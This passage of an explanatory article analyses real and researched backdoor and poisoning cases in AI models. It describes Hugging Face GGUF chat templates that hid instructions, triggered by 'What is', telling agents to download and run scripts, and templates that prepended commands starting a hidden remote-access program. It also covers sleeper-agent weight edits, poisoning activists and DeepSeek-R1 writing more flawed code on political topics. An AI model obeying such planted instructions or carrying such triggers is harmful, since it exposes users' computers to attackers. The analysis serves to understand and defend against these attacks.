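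All five models were in GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer. Each file contains a chat template, a short program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. In three models from the account "timdedid", the template looked for the words "What is" in the user's message. When it found them, it added a fake order for the model to download a script and run it. The order did not appear in the chat window.

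The attack could work only if the user had connected the model to an agent with permission to run commands, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Investigators did not recover the next stage of the attack, so its final purpose is unknown.

This attack links an ordinary question to a harmful action through the template, not the model's weights, although to the user it would look just like a backdoor. It is closer to prompt injection, except that the planted text came in the same file as the model. Düzgün's scanning tool can rebuild the file without the hidden instructions, leaving the weights unchanged. Doing so would not remove a backdoor that the model had learned.

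"What is" also fails NIST's condition that a trigger should be rare, but as with the James Bond title, the attacker wanted innocent users to activate it. Such a common trigger makes the attack more likely to attract attention, because the agent tries to download a script several times a day.

The other account, "Mir2k", did not use a trigger phrase. The template in its two models contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran that command, it would start a program hidden at the end of the model file. The program could steal passwords and give the attacker remote control of the computer.

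Mir2k first published the models with harmless templates and replaced the templates on 26 November, so checking them before that date would have revealed nothing wrong.

People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November, including 1,946 downloads from Mir2k. The "victims" in the title of Düzgün's report are these downloads. The number of people harmed could be much lower, because someone who downloads a file twice counts twice and some people never run what they download. Those who downloaded the Mir2k models before 26 November received the hidden program but not the instruction that would lead them to start it. There is no public account of an agent running the timdedid script for a real user.

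Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* ("Trojans in GGUF models on Hugging Face") that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. But a copy of one model was still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen identified the copy by its digital fingerprint, which matched that of the malicious file. Disabling a repository also does not remove copies that people have already saved.

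Düzgün's scan examined 572,184 chat templates and looked for data hidden after the weights, but did not test what any of the models had learned. Its count of five therefore includes only models that used these particular methods, and can't be used to estimate how many models on the site have a backdoor in their weights. Checking the weights would be much harder, and wrongly flagging 1% of 572,184 models would mean more than 5,700 false alarms.

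### What Microsoft demonstrated

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), published two weeks before Düzgün's report, describes how an attacker could plant such behaviour in the weights of a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. It also reports that the most advanced AI agents can detect these edits, because the altered weights look anomalous. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use the technique in an attack. The study meets only one of the four conditions, because the behaviour is real but the researchers planted it.

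*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), another Microsoft publication from the same week, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. It explains how such an attack can work, but this is not evidence that one has happened. Showing that would require identifying a particular dataset or checkpoint that an attacker had poisoned and other people had then used.

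The Hugging Face files make Microsoft's warning more credible because they show that attackers already publish models to reach people's computers through AI agents. An attacker who can publish a model with a malicious template can also publish one with altered weights, which Düzgün's scan would have missed.

### Activists who publish poisoned text

Some people poison training data openly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes an online movement that wants to make future models less reliable by feeding AI systems misleading or corrupted material. This case meets the condition of intent more clearly than any other because the activists announce their goal.

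But the activists want a model to become worse for everyone, not only when a trigger appears. General damage is also easier to notice than a backdoor, since it lowers the scores that developers already measure.

The 250 documents found sufficient to plant a backdoor all taught the model to respond to one phrase with one kind of output. If 250 activists each publish a web page of different nonsense, the pages do not reinforce one another, and a model trained on billions of other documents may learn very little from them. If the activists agreed on a phrase and a response, they could try to plant a simple backdoor by writing only one page each, but they could not be sure that a developer would collect the pages or that later training would leave the backdoor intact.

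It would also be hard to prove that such a campaign had worked. Chatbots make mistakes anyway, and a developer who found a new mistake would have to trace it to particular pages in an enormous collection of text. A planted phrase is easier to test, because a tester can compare the model's answers with and without it.

### Political terms and flawed code

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that the model often wrote code as good as that of leading competitors, but that its code was more likely to have security flaws when the prompt mentioned a topic that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. Nobody has shown that anyone planted this association in the model.

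Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in about 19% of tests with neutral prompts. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt included the statement that the model was working for an industrial control system in Tibet. References to the Uyghurs or to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code worse.

Cybersecurity Help describes a relative increase in risk of up to 50%, which would raise a 19% rate to 28.5%. For Tibet, the relative increase is about 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Out of 1,000 programs, the model would write about 272 flawed ones instead of 190, so most of the flawed programs would have been flawed without any mention of Tibet. The increase may also come partly from the task rather than the place, since code for industrial control may be harder to secure anywhere. A prompt that changed only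 the place name would test this.

An eight-point increase is small compared with the effects of the planted backdoors researchers have tested, many of which work more than 90% of the time. This is some, but not strong, evidence against a deliberate backdoor, because someone who wanted to weaken software without being caught might prefer a small increase in ordinary mistakes to a flaw in every program.

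CrowdStrike offers an innocent explanation, quoted by the law and security publication Lawfare. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values". Training a model to do so may have taught it to associate terms such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which may then have affected its code. Lawfare connects this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes its output worse in others. CrowdStrike adds that other language models may also have trigger words.

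The range of terms also fits this explanation, because they are well-known political subjects that censorship training would be expected to cover. An attacker who plants a backdoor usually chooses the trigger and can keep it secret. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, lists news coverage of an earlier CrowdStrike finding from September 2025. In those tests, the model wrote nearly twice as many flaws for some groups, including Islamic State. Many developers train their models not to help terrorist organisations, so the poor code for Islamic State could be a side effect of such training.

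The OECD entry classifies the case as an incident, its category for real harm, but describes the intent as speculative. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so the classification adds little to CrowdStrike's own evidence.

Testing an earlier version of the model could narrow down the cause. If the difference appeared only after the stage of training that taught political rules, those rules would be the likely source. Proving intent would take more evidence, such as training examples that paired these topics with insecure code. Without that evidence, DeepSeek-R1 belongs with the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found in normally trained models, although a programmer in Tibet would have the same security flaws whether or not anyone intended them.

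### What the lack of known attacks can show

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously using a physical trigger against a deployed model. This could mean that such attacks are very rare, or that people do not recognise them.

The second explanation is plausible because a backdoor's errors look like ordinary errors. By the time someone investigates an accident, the attacker may have removed the sticker or switched off the laser, and the investigator would need a reason to suspect the model's training data.

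A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. If each attack has an independent chance r of becoming publicly known, the chance of hearing nothing after n attacks is

$$(1-r)^n$$

The table gives the number of attacks at which this chance falls below 5%, so that silence would be surprising.

| Chance that an attack becomes known | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

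Finding no reports of attacks would be good evidence that there had been fewer than five if half of all attacks were reported, but there could have been dozens if only one in a hundred was.

The chance that a backdoor attack is discovered probably depends on its target. A sticker on a road sign could cause errors in many cars, so the manufacturer might notice that the errors cluster at one junction. An intruder wearing a particular pair of sunglasses needs to get past a face-recognition system only once, and the system would log a normal entry by an authorised employee. The lack of reported attacks is therefore stronger evidence that none have occurred on road signs than that none have occurred at building entrances.

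Physical attacks are probably rare, because several steps all have to succeed. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that a car manufacturer uses the poisoned photos, a 1 in 4 chance that the backdoor still works in the finished car, and a 1 in 2 chance that the attacker can find such a car and show it the trigger. The attack then has a 1 in 160 chance of success. An attacker who trains the model for the manufacturer would have much better odds, but few people are in that position.

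Most attackers also have easier options. Someone who wants a car to misread a sign can try tape or a projector, and someone who wants drivers to miss the sign can cover it with a bag. Attackers who target people who download models can use ordinary malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release that contained password-stealing software, so the attacker did not have to train a model or plant a trigger in one. The fake copy had more than 200,000 listed downloads before Hugging Face removed it, over 80 times as many as the five models that Düzgün found.

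The accounts that published those five models controlled everything in the files, so they could have trained a backdoor into the weights. They changed the template instead, which takes far less work. This suggests that attackers do not yet need learned backdoors to reach their victims. However, Düzgün's scan would have counted a model with a backdoor in its weights as clean, so it could not have found attackers who used that method.
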